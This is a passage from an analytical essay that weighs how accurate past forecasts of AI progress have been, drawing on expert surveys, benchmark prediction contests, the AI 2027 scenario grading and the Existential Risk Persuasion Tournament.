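Alexander attributes the contrast to respondents choosing a number of years that sounds reasonable, a habit he also sees in forecasts of AGI. He says that in both surveys they gave easy-sounding tasks about three years, medium-difficulty ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. Machines did many of the medium-difficulty tasks about six years after the first survey, so the same answer was roughly right in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022, though it reflected no more insight the first time.

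The answers in his tables are suspiciously round, like the AGI dates that Ford collected. The even-odds answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks in 2016, and exactly five years for 16 of them in 2022.

However, the most common forecast changed between 2016 and 2022, which is a problem for his account. Of the 15 tasks that researchers put ten years away in 2016, they put eight five years away in 2022. The expected date for those eight moved from 2026 to 2027, which is roughly what would happen if researchers had a real date in mind and learned little that changed it. The idea that researchers keep repeating the same number of years fits the nearest tasks better. For example, they put folding laundry five and a half years away in 2016 and five years away in 2022.

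In 2016, researchers gave AI even odds of matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition within 35 years. In 2022, they gave it even odds within five. The same estimate for proving publishable theorems fell from 50 years to 15. Alexander treats these mathematics forecasts as outliers because they pull the average change well below the typical change of three years, but they are the clearest cases of researchers changing their minds about a task.

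The 2022 and 2023 surveys also suggest that researchers don't always place milestones the same number of years away. Sumability's *AI Experts Drastically Accelerate Timeline Predictions for Key Milestones*, a short summary of the 2023 results, reports that the predicted dates for tasks moved about a year earlier on average between the two surveys. If researchers had given the same number of years each time, the dates would have moved a year later. The summary is a weak source, but a shift to earlier dates is plausible because ChatGPT came out between the surveys.

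None of this shows that the 2016 result came from skill. Few people answered both surveys, so some of the difference may come from who replied. However the researchers reasoned, their good score depended on when a few systems appeared, which they had no obvious way to foresee. Alexander's account is best taken as partial, since it is strong for the tasks that researchers had thought about least but wrong for mathematics.

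### One event, two dates

Survey answers about AGI have the same weakness to a greater degree. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only within 122 years.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task in every occupation, so it can't arrive before full automation is feasible. But the researchers predicted that HLMI would arrive 77 years before full automation became feasible. Other researchers gave the probability of each happening within the next twenty years, and their median answers were 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

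The order of the questions may explain part of this. Researchers who answered about full automation had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated. They had then thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to go, and those who named years gave it a 50% chance of being automated within a hundred years. Thinking about that occupation would naturally lead them to give a late date for *all* occupations. Researchers asked about HLMI directly hadn't answered these questions first. We can't tell from this which answer is better, since people can just as easily give a hard case too much weight as overlook it.

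Smaller changes of wording also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues estimated that researchers asked to name years for HLMI gave dates about 29% nearer than researchers asked to name probabilities. Only a third of the 2016 group said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would come, and 39% said they had thought about it a lot or a great deal, so Alexander's suspicion that researchers make up such dates on the spot may be true of only some of them.

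The gap has lasted through all four surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the respondent numbers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, gives the 2022 and 2023 dates for full automation.

| Answers from | Researchers | HLMI, even odds | Full automation, even odds | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
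| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

VentureBeat gives the 2022 date for HLMI as 2060, which would make that year's gap 104.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved two years earlier, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. It is hard to think of AI news that should push the two in opposite directions. Both dates moved sharply earlier after ChatGPT's release, so respondents seem to use some of the same evidence for both questions, even though they give different dates.

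The gap between researchers' forecasts for HLMI and full automation has halved since 2022, but it has grown relative to the forecasts themselves since 2016. In 2016, researchers put HLMI 45 years away and full automation 122 years away, 2.7 times as far. In December 2024, they put HLMI 18 years away and full automation 74 years away, about four times as far. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that researchers have become more consistent.

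The choice of question has affected researchers' forecasts more than eight years of news. The forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years between 2016 and 2024, but switching from one question to the other in the latest survey moves it 56 years. Someone could therefore cite the same survey to say that AI researchers expect human-level machines in 16 years or in 72. The argument from Go suggests correcting such dates for past errors, but that correction would be much smaller than the difference the wording makes.

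### Ten years on

By mid-2026, ten years after the first survey, the date by which researchers gave a task even odds of being done had arrived for 28 of the 32 tasks. One group of researchers had given the probability that each task would be done within ten years, and their answers add up to about 13 tasks. The other group had named years instead, and interpolating between their answers gives about 18. Levermore and Alexander graded only the second, more optimistic group's forecasts.

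Their verdicts are now more than three years old. The last column below updates seven of the tasks to late 2026, but with informal judgements rather than a published grading.

| Task | Even odds, 2016 survey | Even odds, 2022 survey | Done by mid-2023? | Informal verdict on the 2016 date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | No | Almost certainly too late, by about 25 years |
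| Prove new, publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | No | Disputed, but probably far too late |
| School history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Yes (Alexander), no (Levermore) | About right |
| Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | No | Unsettled |
| Song that passes for a given artist's | 2026 | 2027 | No | Unsettled |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | No | Too early |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | No | Too early |

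The last two even-odds dates were too early, even if robots and game programs have done the tasks since, because both dates had passed when Alexander found the tasks still undone in 2023. The researchers surveyed in 2016 also gave laundry a 90% chance within ten years, and that forecast also came due in mid-2026.

The theorem-proving milestone is the hardest to judge. It requires a machine to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously", at the standard of top journals, and to come up with the theorems itself. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Many had machine-checked proofs, but OpenAI warned that the unchecked results could contain errors. A batch this large comes close to meeting the "routinely" requirement, but it doesn't show that referees would accept the manuscripts or that the model chose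 its own questions.

The conclusion about the Putnam milestone is safer, though it is an inference. Putnam problems are far easier than research because they have known solutions and are meant for undergraduates. If even a modest share of the manuscripts is correct, a leading laboratory could build a machine that matches the best entrants. The researchers surveyed in 2016 who gave probabilities put the chance of that within ten years at 5%, and they gave the theorem milestone the same chance.

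The 2022 researchers' Putnam date of 2027 was much closer than the first group's 2051, although their forecasts were worse for nearly everything that ChatGPT could do. They were still cautious about research, as was the 2023 group. VentureBeat reports that the 2023 group put publishable theorems 22 years away, in about 2045, and solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away.

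Few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today, according to an international panel whose report is summarised in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026). The panel includes mathematics among the fields people had thought beyond AI's reach. Survey forecasts support the panel's account for mathematics in 2016, but not for school essays, because some of the researchers surveyed correctly predicted the year AI would be able to write them seven years ahead.

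The accuracy of the song forecast depends on what counts as success. Researchers forecast when a machine could compose a song good enough for the Top 40, but a song can be good enough without reaching the chart, or reach it because listeners are curious about a machine. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected both a Top 40 song and a New York Times bestseller before 2030. In 2016, researchers had expected the bestseller to take thirty years.

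By mid-2023, Alexander had counted 11 tasks as achieved. Adding the Putnam would make 12, and adding theorems would make 13, the number that the researchers who named probabilities had expected by now. Current systems may well also manage translation at the level of an untrained bilingual, telephone banking, and reading aloud like a voice actor. Those three would bring the count to 16, between the forecasts from the two halves of the survey, but for each one someone would have to judge whether the machine is as good as the person.

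## How accurate have recent forecasts of AI progress been?

Many of the survey respondents seem to have picked a round number of years. Since about 2021, other forecasters have been more careful. They compete for prizes, write out their reasoning, or publish numerical forecasts at the start of a year and score them at the end. Most of their forecasts are about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Companies and universities report their scores on these, so anyone can usually check the forecasts. These forecasters have still made large errors, some too high and some too low.

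### The jump on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other two benchmarks test whether programs can recognise what happens in short videos and what is shown in pictures altered to fool them. Between 60 and 70 people competed for $5,000 per benchmark by predicting the best score any program would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

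In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) graded the first year of forecasts himself. His research group had built the MATH benchmark, but he had no obvious stake in whether the forecasters did well.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

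The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach 52% in 2025, and it came within two points of that three years early. On both MATH and MMLU, the result fell outside the forecasters' 90% probability range. If their ranges had been right and the four questions unrelated, the chance of two or more such misses would have been about 5%. But the MATH and MMLU questions were related, because both depend on progress in language models, so the misses are partly the same mistake.

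Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain the miss on MMLU but not the one on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record on other subjects, thought that even without the limit he would very likely have given a MATH score as high as the actual one less than a 5% chance. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3%.

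The size of the error depends heavily on the exact deadline. The forecasts came due on 30 June 2022, the same day Minerva's makers announced that the language model had raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and people would now cite the contest as a case of forecasters expecting too much of AI. Either way, the forecasters gave too little probability to a sudden jump. A contest with one deadline a year can't show much more about how fast they thought AI was moving.

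Steinhardt guessed, based only on informal conversations, that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He made his own forecasts for the second year and compared them with the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, and he had thought a higher score slightly more likely than not. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, and he had given a 66% chance to a lower one. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of about 72.5% shortly before their forecasts closed.

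He ranked the Metaculus crowd first, about level with himself, followed by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The ranking was based on two questions, and he was grading his own forecasts along with the others. Because the tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, he judged its entrants largely against Metaculus's updated forecasts for 2024, which favours those who agreed with Metaculus.

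He also checked the reasoning behind his forecast. He had listed ways programs might improve on MATH and thought they could easily add about 14 points. By his count the gain was 18 points, mostly from sources on his list, although he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. Feng-hsiung Hsu got the date right in his Go forecast but for the wrong reasons, and scoring forecasts by date alone would not distinguish his from one like this.

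Forecasters outside the AI companies were partly predicting results that the companies already had. GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and one participant in the Hypermind contest wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before it was public. Outside forecasters had been in the same position when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in private.

### Experts and a hard programming test

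The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which gave the conditional AGI median of 2050, also forecasts benchmark scores. In November and December 2025, the institute asked the panel to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

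The institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. It runs the panel, so it had no reason to make the experts look bad, but its conclusion rests on very few problems. A reader commented under the article that the section had 15 problems at the time. A score of 14% is about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. An expert who guessed two based on that record was off by three problems.

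The problems also change every quarter, and models may do worse on later sets. Lower scores can't make the forecast correct, because the institute counts the best score on any set, so the outcome will be at least 33%. But counting the best score makes the result weaker evidence that AI has progressed faster than experts expected, since each additional set is another chance for the problems to suit a particular model. The panel also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting 60% or more by 2030, and they may still prove right.

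### AI 2027 and other early dates

AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, describes events in enough detail to check. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from early 2026, compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimates that, overall, the quantities it measured advanced at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and it judges most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

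| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |

The score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when the scenario was written. The scenario predicted that it would rise 13 points, to 85%, but it rose 2.5 points, to 74.5%.

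The forecasters graded their own work and had an interest in the result, since their current forecasts get attention partly because of this one. But they didn't report the most flattering number. The mean of their 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they consider less informative, so they averaged by category instead and got the lower figure.

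Their grade for coding depends on which version of their forecast the grader uses, and a hostile grader would have used only the less favourable one. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of programming task that a system can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by their model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error.

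The prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research got the lowest grade, 17%. In Second Thoughts, a newsletter that discussed an outside review of the scenario, one of the scenario's authors replied that this grade came mostly from a change in the starting point. After the scenario came out, METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers took *longer* on their tasks with the AI tools of early 2025. The authors then lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, which also lowered their estimate for the end of the year, even though the speed-up may have been growing about as fast as they had predicted.

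A pace of 65% sounds like a serious failure, but it moves the dates by only a year or so. If the pace stays the same, each date in the scenario moves to

new date = April 2025 + (time from April 2025 to the scenario's date) ÷ 0.65

The scenario has AI automating coding and becoming superhuman during 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), which moves the start of the period to December 2027 and the end to mid-2029. At 75%, the average of the individual predictions, the period would run from August 2027 to December 2028. The authors expect computing power to grow more slowly from now on, so they put the period a little later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The scenario's slow first year gives little support to a forecast of AGI in 2090. The calculation also assumes that a pace measured over nine months will hold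 for several years, which is a strong assumption.

It isn't clear that the AI 2027 scenario should count as a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in an interview with the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that its timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they gave up some plausibility for more detail. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

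Lifland's record shows how hard it is to use a forecaster's past errors to correct his dates. In 2021 he expected far too little progress on MATH, and in 2025 he helped write a scenario with far too much progress on SWE-bench Verified. A reader who moved Lifland's dates earlier because of the first error would have made the second one worse.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", which gave AI 2027 much of its authority, also predicted some developments too late and others too early. Astral Codex Ten's favourable account of the essay lists several examples. The essay predicted that America would restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-made propaganda that hadn't happened. Scott Alexander, who wrote the account, is a co-author of AI 2027.

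Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars were too early by much more. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but no such drive took place. In April 2019 he promised more than a million driverless taxis for 2020. Tesla began offering paid rides in June 2025, in one city, with an employee in the passenger seat. Tesla was already charging customers for the self-driving feature when Musk made these forecasts, so they may reflect his interest in selling cars more than what he believed.

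Bold forecasts that weren't tied to a product have also failed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of predictions posted online, includes one person's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did.

Metaculus's median date for what it calls "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. Even a sound forecast moves later as time passes without the event, so the shift does not by itself show that the earlier date was wrong. Suppose that in August 2025 someone was certain the event would come within six years and thought it equally likely at any time in that period. Their median was August 2028. A year later, with no other news, five years remain and their median is February 2029, six months later, though they made no mistake. The shift is a reason to give the old median less weight than the new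 one, but nobody can score either until the event occurs.

### The contest for 2025

A single forecaster can be lucky, so contests with many entrants are more useful. The largest recent one on AI is a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers on the subject. It drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project also worked on that analysis, so people who had published short timelines helped to judge the forecasts. However, most of the outcomes are published scores, which leaves little room for bias.

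| Question, for the end of 2025 | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research on machine learning) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (breaking into computer systems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
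| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Three of the five benchmark forecasts were at least slightly too low, one was too high, and the one for FrontierMath was almost exact, partly by accident. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was roughly 30% too low and the median made after it was roughly 10% too high, but these errors offset each other when the answers were combined.

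About a third of respondents also chose to give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the result, with an average of 81%. This looks like good calibration, and is much better than Hypermind's in 2022. But everyone was forecasting the same five numbers, so if one company had released a strong model in January instead of December, a hundred ranges could have missed the result. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

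The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the level of danger it assigned to its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives a Brier score of (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) ÷ 3, or about 0.26. Forecasting 50% for each would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. Many respondents doubted that models could give non-experts real help with such weapons. Some also assumed that OpenAI would avoid reporting bad news about itself, so the forecasts were partly about the company's candour.

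People with short AGI timelines did no better at forecasting benchmark progress than people with longer ones. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 had an average score of −0.014, against +0.059 for those who expected it later, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a difference in averages that size would arise by chance about two times in five. The short-timeline group expected faster progress on the benchmarks, and its forecasts were neither clearly too fast nor clearly too slow.

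We can learn little from AI Digest's survey about people who expect AGI in fifty or a hundred years, because hardly any of them took part. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The survey therefore compared people who expected HLMI in about five years with people who mostly expected it in ten or fifteen. AI Digest recruited the respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less.

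A person can also have long timelines and still expect fast progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how much one can infer about AGI from benchmark scores, so checking the accuracy of their benchmark forecasts would not settle that disagreement.

Doing well one year also doesn't guarantee much for the next. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third of the 421. In mid-January 2026 she published predictions for the year, including one for the length of software task that AI would be able to complete half the time. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that this forecast already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

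### Marking one's own forecasts

Almost all the forecasters in this record graded their own predictions or helped grade them. Forecasters who grade themselves usually know what they meant, but they also decide the doubtful cases. Cotra had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. During the summer she decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but when she looked more closely she found the result more ambiguous. An outside grader might have marked the prediction right or wrong without mentioning the doubt.

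Miles Brundage, whose collection of Go predictions came out the day before AlphaGo met Lee Sedol, was early and unusually open in scoring his own AI forecasts. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) scores eleven of his predictions, seven of which came true, and reports a Brier score of 0.22, a little better than the 0.25 he would have got by giving every prediction a 50% chance. Two of the correct predictions, which he called freebies, were that nobody would build human-level AI in 2017 (95% confidence) and that no person would beat AlphaGo (90%). Without those two, the remaining nine score about 0.26, slightly worse than chance.

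He did best when he could extrapolate from a trend. For instance, he plotted AI's record median score across Atari games, relative to a professional games tester, and gave an 80% chance that it would end the year between 300% and 500%. It ended at 434%. In all four forecasts he got wrong, he expected progress that didn't come in time. They included a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved and a 70% chance of something "really impressive" in transfer learning, where a program applies what it has learned on one task to another. He blamed the first miss partly on one optimistic expert, and the second on how fashionable the subject was.

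Marking the three forecasts of Atari scores as true required a judgment about computing power. The 434% result came from a system that used far more computing power than its predecessors. Marc Bellemare, an expert whom Brundage had asked to help with the grading, thought that none of the three forecasts would have come true with equal computing power. Counting them as false would worsen the overall score to about 0.30. Marking them true was fair, however, because Brundage had said nothing about computing power when he made the forecasts. The question of whether to adjust for computing power had also come up in judging whether AlphaGo was ahead of its trend.

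Others publish a hit rate, which is harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review published by an investor, counts 53% of its 59 graded predictions since 2018 as right, or 66% with partial credit. One of the hits was a prediction that the chip company Nvidia would fail to complete its purchase of the processor designer Arm. Without stated probabilities, readers can't tell whether 53% is good, since it would be remarkably good for a list of long shots but poor for safe bets, which should come in near 100%.

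### Test scores and real-world use

Epoch AI concludes that forecasts for 2025 were mostly right about benchmarks but less accurate about AI's effects on the world. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

Public worry about technology, AI-made propaganda and driverless taxis all arrived later or on a smaller scale than some forecasters expected, which fits Patel's remark. Revenue does not fit it. Customers pay for AI because they find some use for it, and forecasters guessed about half the true figure for 2025. This was partly because the survey gave the three companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2024 as $4.7 billion, when it was closer to $6.4 billion. The bolder respondents tripled the survey's figure, but tripling the correct one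 would still have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

Some people have also graded revenue forecasts too soon. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the predictions in "Situational Awareness", a widely read 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. The scorecard did not count the essay's revenue forecast of about $100 billion a year as a success, because OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $45 billion combined in the spring of 2026. By August, press reports put the two companies above $100 billion combined. Anthropic alone was reportedly past $65 billion, more than the $55 billion that AI 2027 had forecast for its leading company in 2026.

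Forecasters have tended to be more accurate when they had a recent series of measurements to extend. This accounts for their record better than a simple tendency to be too cautious about tests and too hopeful about use. Brundage had such a series for Atari, and the 2025 entrants had one for most of their benchmarks. The 2021 MATH forecasters had only a couple of very poor early results, and nobody had a series for public alarm about AI. Even a good series helps only while the growth rate holds, as the revenue forecasts showed.

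Reliability may explain some of the rest. A benchmark measures the share of tasks a program gets right, and in 2025 a program could set a record on SWE-bench Verified while failing one task in five. A self-driving car that mishandles one junction in five is useless as a taxi, so a benchmark score can rise without bringing a product closer to sale. In Steinhardt's first contest, programs fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, which measures how well they handle pictures deliberately altered to make them fail.

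## Does accuracy on milestones carry over to AGI?

Someone can forecast benchmark scores well and still not know when AGI will arrive, or be badly wrong about Go and right about AGI. An error about Go counts against an AGI date only if Go and AGI are similar targets, the two forecasts cover similar lengths of time, forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another, and whatever went wrong with the Go forecasts also affects the AGI forecasts. The argument from broken promises relies on much the same assumptions, though its forecasters were too early rather than too late.

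### Go and AGI as targets

Go has fixed rules, and anyone can count the board at the end to see who won. A program can therefore play itself millions of times and learn from every result without a person judging anything. Most human work isn't like that. A manager may wait years to find out whether a decision was good, and her colleagues may still disagree.

There is no agreed test for when AGI has been achieved, whereas match results showed that AlphaGo had won. To settle a question about AGI in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a large forecasting contest, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

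The tournament also had a question about "advanced AI", with a checklist that is easier to apply. One system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to catch it out, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave even odds that such a system would exist by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as much as that would. They evidently thought a program could pass every test on the checklist and still be a long way from AGI.

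Their answers about AGI itself also depended on the wording. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years, meaning by the end of 2072. Two extra years can't plausibly explain that difference. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%.

A defender of the argument from Go can reply that the targets have turned out to be more alike than they looked. In 2016, writing school essays, writing computer programs and solving contest mathematics seemed to be separate problems, but language models then improved at all of them together. One team in the tournament wrote that AI had made major progress in almost all its standard sub-areas within five years, from speech recognition to robotics. When some forecasters objected that machines generalise poorly, others pointed to Gato, a single DeepMind network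 that plays Atari games, captions pictures and controls a robot arm.

This is a good reply, because an expert who treats each human ability as a separate problem will keep giving dates that are too late if one method solves many of them. But the features that made Go convenient still matter. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have even odds of completing some programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades. It covers only tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. An error about Go is therefore better evidence about this kind of programming than about work whose quality people can't easily judge, and AGI has to do both kinds of work.

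### Looking fifty years ahead

Rémi Coulom expected a winning Go program in about ten years, and it took about two. Suppose someone now expects AGI in 2090, 64 years away. Correcting for Coulom's error by subtracting eight years gives 2082, while dividing the 64 years by five, because his estimate was five times too long, gives about 2039. Choosing between these corrections requires knowing how forecasting errors grow with the length of the forecast.

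Hardly anyone has measured forecasting accuracy over long periods. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that most arguments about them rested on anecdotes. People listed old predictions that had come true to show that long-range forecasting was possible, or failed ones to show that it wasn't. People who argue from Go or from broken promises about AI select their examples in the same way.

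Muehlhauser found a few systematic studies of old technology forecasts and commissioned another, but he concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of them. One reason was that many of the old forecasts were too vague to grade. In 1964, for example, someone predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could only do well on IQ tests would count as "high-IQ", or one that beat people at chess.

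Other forecasters of the period made precise predictions that came close. One predicted in 1980 that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, and it was about 6.1 billion. Another predicted in 1972 that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. But both were extending slow, steady trends, and two hand-picked examples don't show how accurate forecasts were on average.

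Even precise forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. It is also usually unclear how well random guessing would have done. A random guess about whether a president will still be in office has a 50% chance of being right, but there is no obvious way to guess the year of an invention at random. In one of the studies, Fye and colleagues (2013) concluded that long-term technology forecasts did worse than guessing, but Muehlhauser didn't find the study's definition of guessing convincing.

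Muehlhauser thought the best evidence came from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent years scoring the predictions of political experts. Tetlock wrote careful questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same over ten years. Some forecasts were for 25 years ahead. But when he published his results in 2005, none of the 25-year forecasts and only a few of the ten-year ones had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly concern three to five years. People sometimes cite them to show that expert accuracy declines towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser checked and found that accuracy did decline, but by less than he had assumed.

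Superforecasters earned their reputation in a later project of Tetlock's, where most questions were about events one to six months away. Fifty years is a hundred times longer than six months. Their record is therefore no reason to trust a forecast of AGI in the 2070s, and a bad record on such short-range questions would be little reason to reject one.

### A tournament to test whether skill persists

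The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was partly meant to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future. Williams reports that the participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts over four stages.

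There were 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about 2100. The organisers could pay participants for accuracy on the short-term questions. Nobody could wait until 2100 to be paid, so the organisers rewarded participants on the long-term questions for predicting the other participants' answers. This gave people a reason to think carefully, but a participant could predict the others' answers well even if those answers were all wrong.

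The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. AI experts expected AI that met the checklist's definition of advanced AI by 2046, and superforecasters expected it by 2060. AI experts gave a 46% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 20.5%. Only nine experts answered the checklist question, and only five answered the one about Bostrom.

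The experts weren't typical of their professions either. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

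By 2025, 38 of the questions had reached their deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares the forecasts with what happened. Four of the results concerned AI, and each figure below is the probability a group gave to the actual outcome. QuALITY tests how well a program understands long passages of text, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school pupils.

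| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The group with the earlier AGI dates predicted AI progress more accurately, which is some evidence that accuracy on milestones carries over to AGI, as the argument from Go assumes. Superforecasters who had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Olympiad had good reason to wonder whether their AGI date of 2060 was also too late. The institute's more recent panel of superforecasters gives an earlier date, though for a different definition of AGI.

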